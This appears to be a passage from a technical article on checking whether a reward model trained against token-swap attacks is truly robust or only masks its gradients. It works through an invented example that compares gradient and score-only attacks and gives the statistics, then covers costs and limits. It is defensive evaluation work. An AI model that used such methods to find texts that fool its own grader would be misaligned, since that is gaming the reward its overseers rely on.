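| A gap appears when each attack proposes its own edits and disappears when they share the same lists. | Different feasible sets |

These explanations can be true together. In particular, training may make a grader more robust and mask its gradients at the same time.

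### An invented example

Suppose a developer has trained a reward model to resist token swaps and runs the test on 200 prompts, with one rejected answer each and a budget of 16,000 queries per answer. All the numbers are invented.

| Grader | Gradient attack | Score-only attack | Score-only lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 50% | −20 |
| Reference with fine rounding | 49% | 50% | +1 |
| Trained | 38% | 40% | +2 |
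| Trained, with borrowed gradient | 52% | 40% | −12 |

The gradient attack's lead over the score-only attack is 22 points smaller on the trained grader than on the reference grader, about the same change as when the developer removed the gradient on purpose. This suggests masking, but the two attacks nearly tie on the trained grader, so someone looking only for a clear score-only win would find no sign of it.

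To find the uncertainty, the developer calculates the change separately for each prompt. Let S and G be 1 if the score-only and gradient attacks succeed and 0 if they fail. For each prompt:

d = (S − G on the trained grader) − (S − G on the reference grader)

Suppose d is 2 for 6 prompts, 1 for 54, 0 for 118 and −1 for 22. The mean is (12 + 54 − 22) / 200 = 0.22. The standard deviation is about 0.67, so the standard error is 0.67 / √200, or about 0.048. The 95% interval is 0.22 ± 1.96 × 0.048, or about 13 to 31 percentage points. Treating the four success rates as independent would give a wider interval, from 9 to 35 points. If each prompt had several rejected answers, the developer would average d within each prompt first, because answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

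The small edit sets help explain the change. Exhaustive search finds fooling texts for 90 of the 200 answers on the reference grader and for 60 on the trained one, so some of the robustness is real. With 1,000 queries per answer, the gradient attack succeeds on 81 of the 90 but only 30 of the 60, so its obscurity rises from 9/200 = 0.045 to 30/200 = 0.15. The score-only attack succeeds on 60 of the 90 and 42 of the 60, which is about the same share. The remaining fooling texts are therefore harder to find with the gradient, but about as easy to find from scores alone.

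The borrowed gradient restores 14 of the 32 points that the gradient attack lost. Real robustness may account for the other 18, or the repair may be incomplete. The developer can conclude that the training helped, but by less than the full drop from 70% to 38%.

### Costs and limits

The seven attack runs in this example need up to 22 million queries, and the exhaustive searches on two graders need another 46 million. Tamber and colleagues' day-long HotFlip tests each scored between 7 and 29 million texts, judging by the average step counts. At that rate, the whole example would take about two to ten days on one GPU. An LLM judge that samples its reasoning would need much more GPU time, because each score would require several long replies.

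Many public reward models have no reference version, and an outside tester usually can't train one without the original data. Human raters also have to check the successful edits. A developer who can't do all of this could start with the reference grader and fine rounding, which show whether the gradient attack is worth comparing against.

A more basic objection is that no finite set of attacks proves a grader robust. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that covering every known attack is not an achievable goal, and Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test rather than the ultimate attack. The design addresses the narrower question of whether a particular gradient attack failed because the gradients were uninformative. It can also prove robustness within the small edit sets, because exhaustive search tries every edit in them.

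For image graders, median smoothing gives guarantees over larger sets. It scores many noisy copies of an image and takes the median, which limits how far any change within a given distance can move the score. Gushchin and colleagues tested it and similar methods, and found that all of them required a lot of computation and that their guarantees didn't extend to new images.
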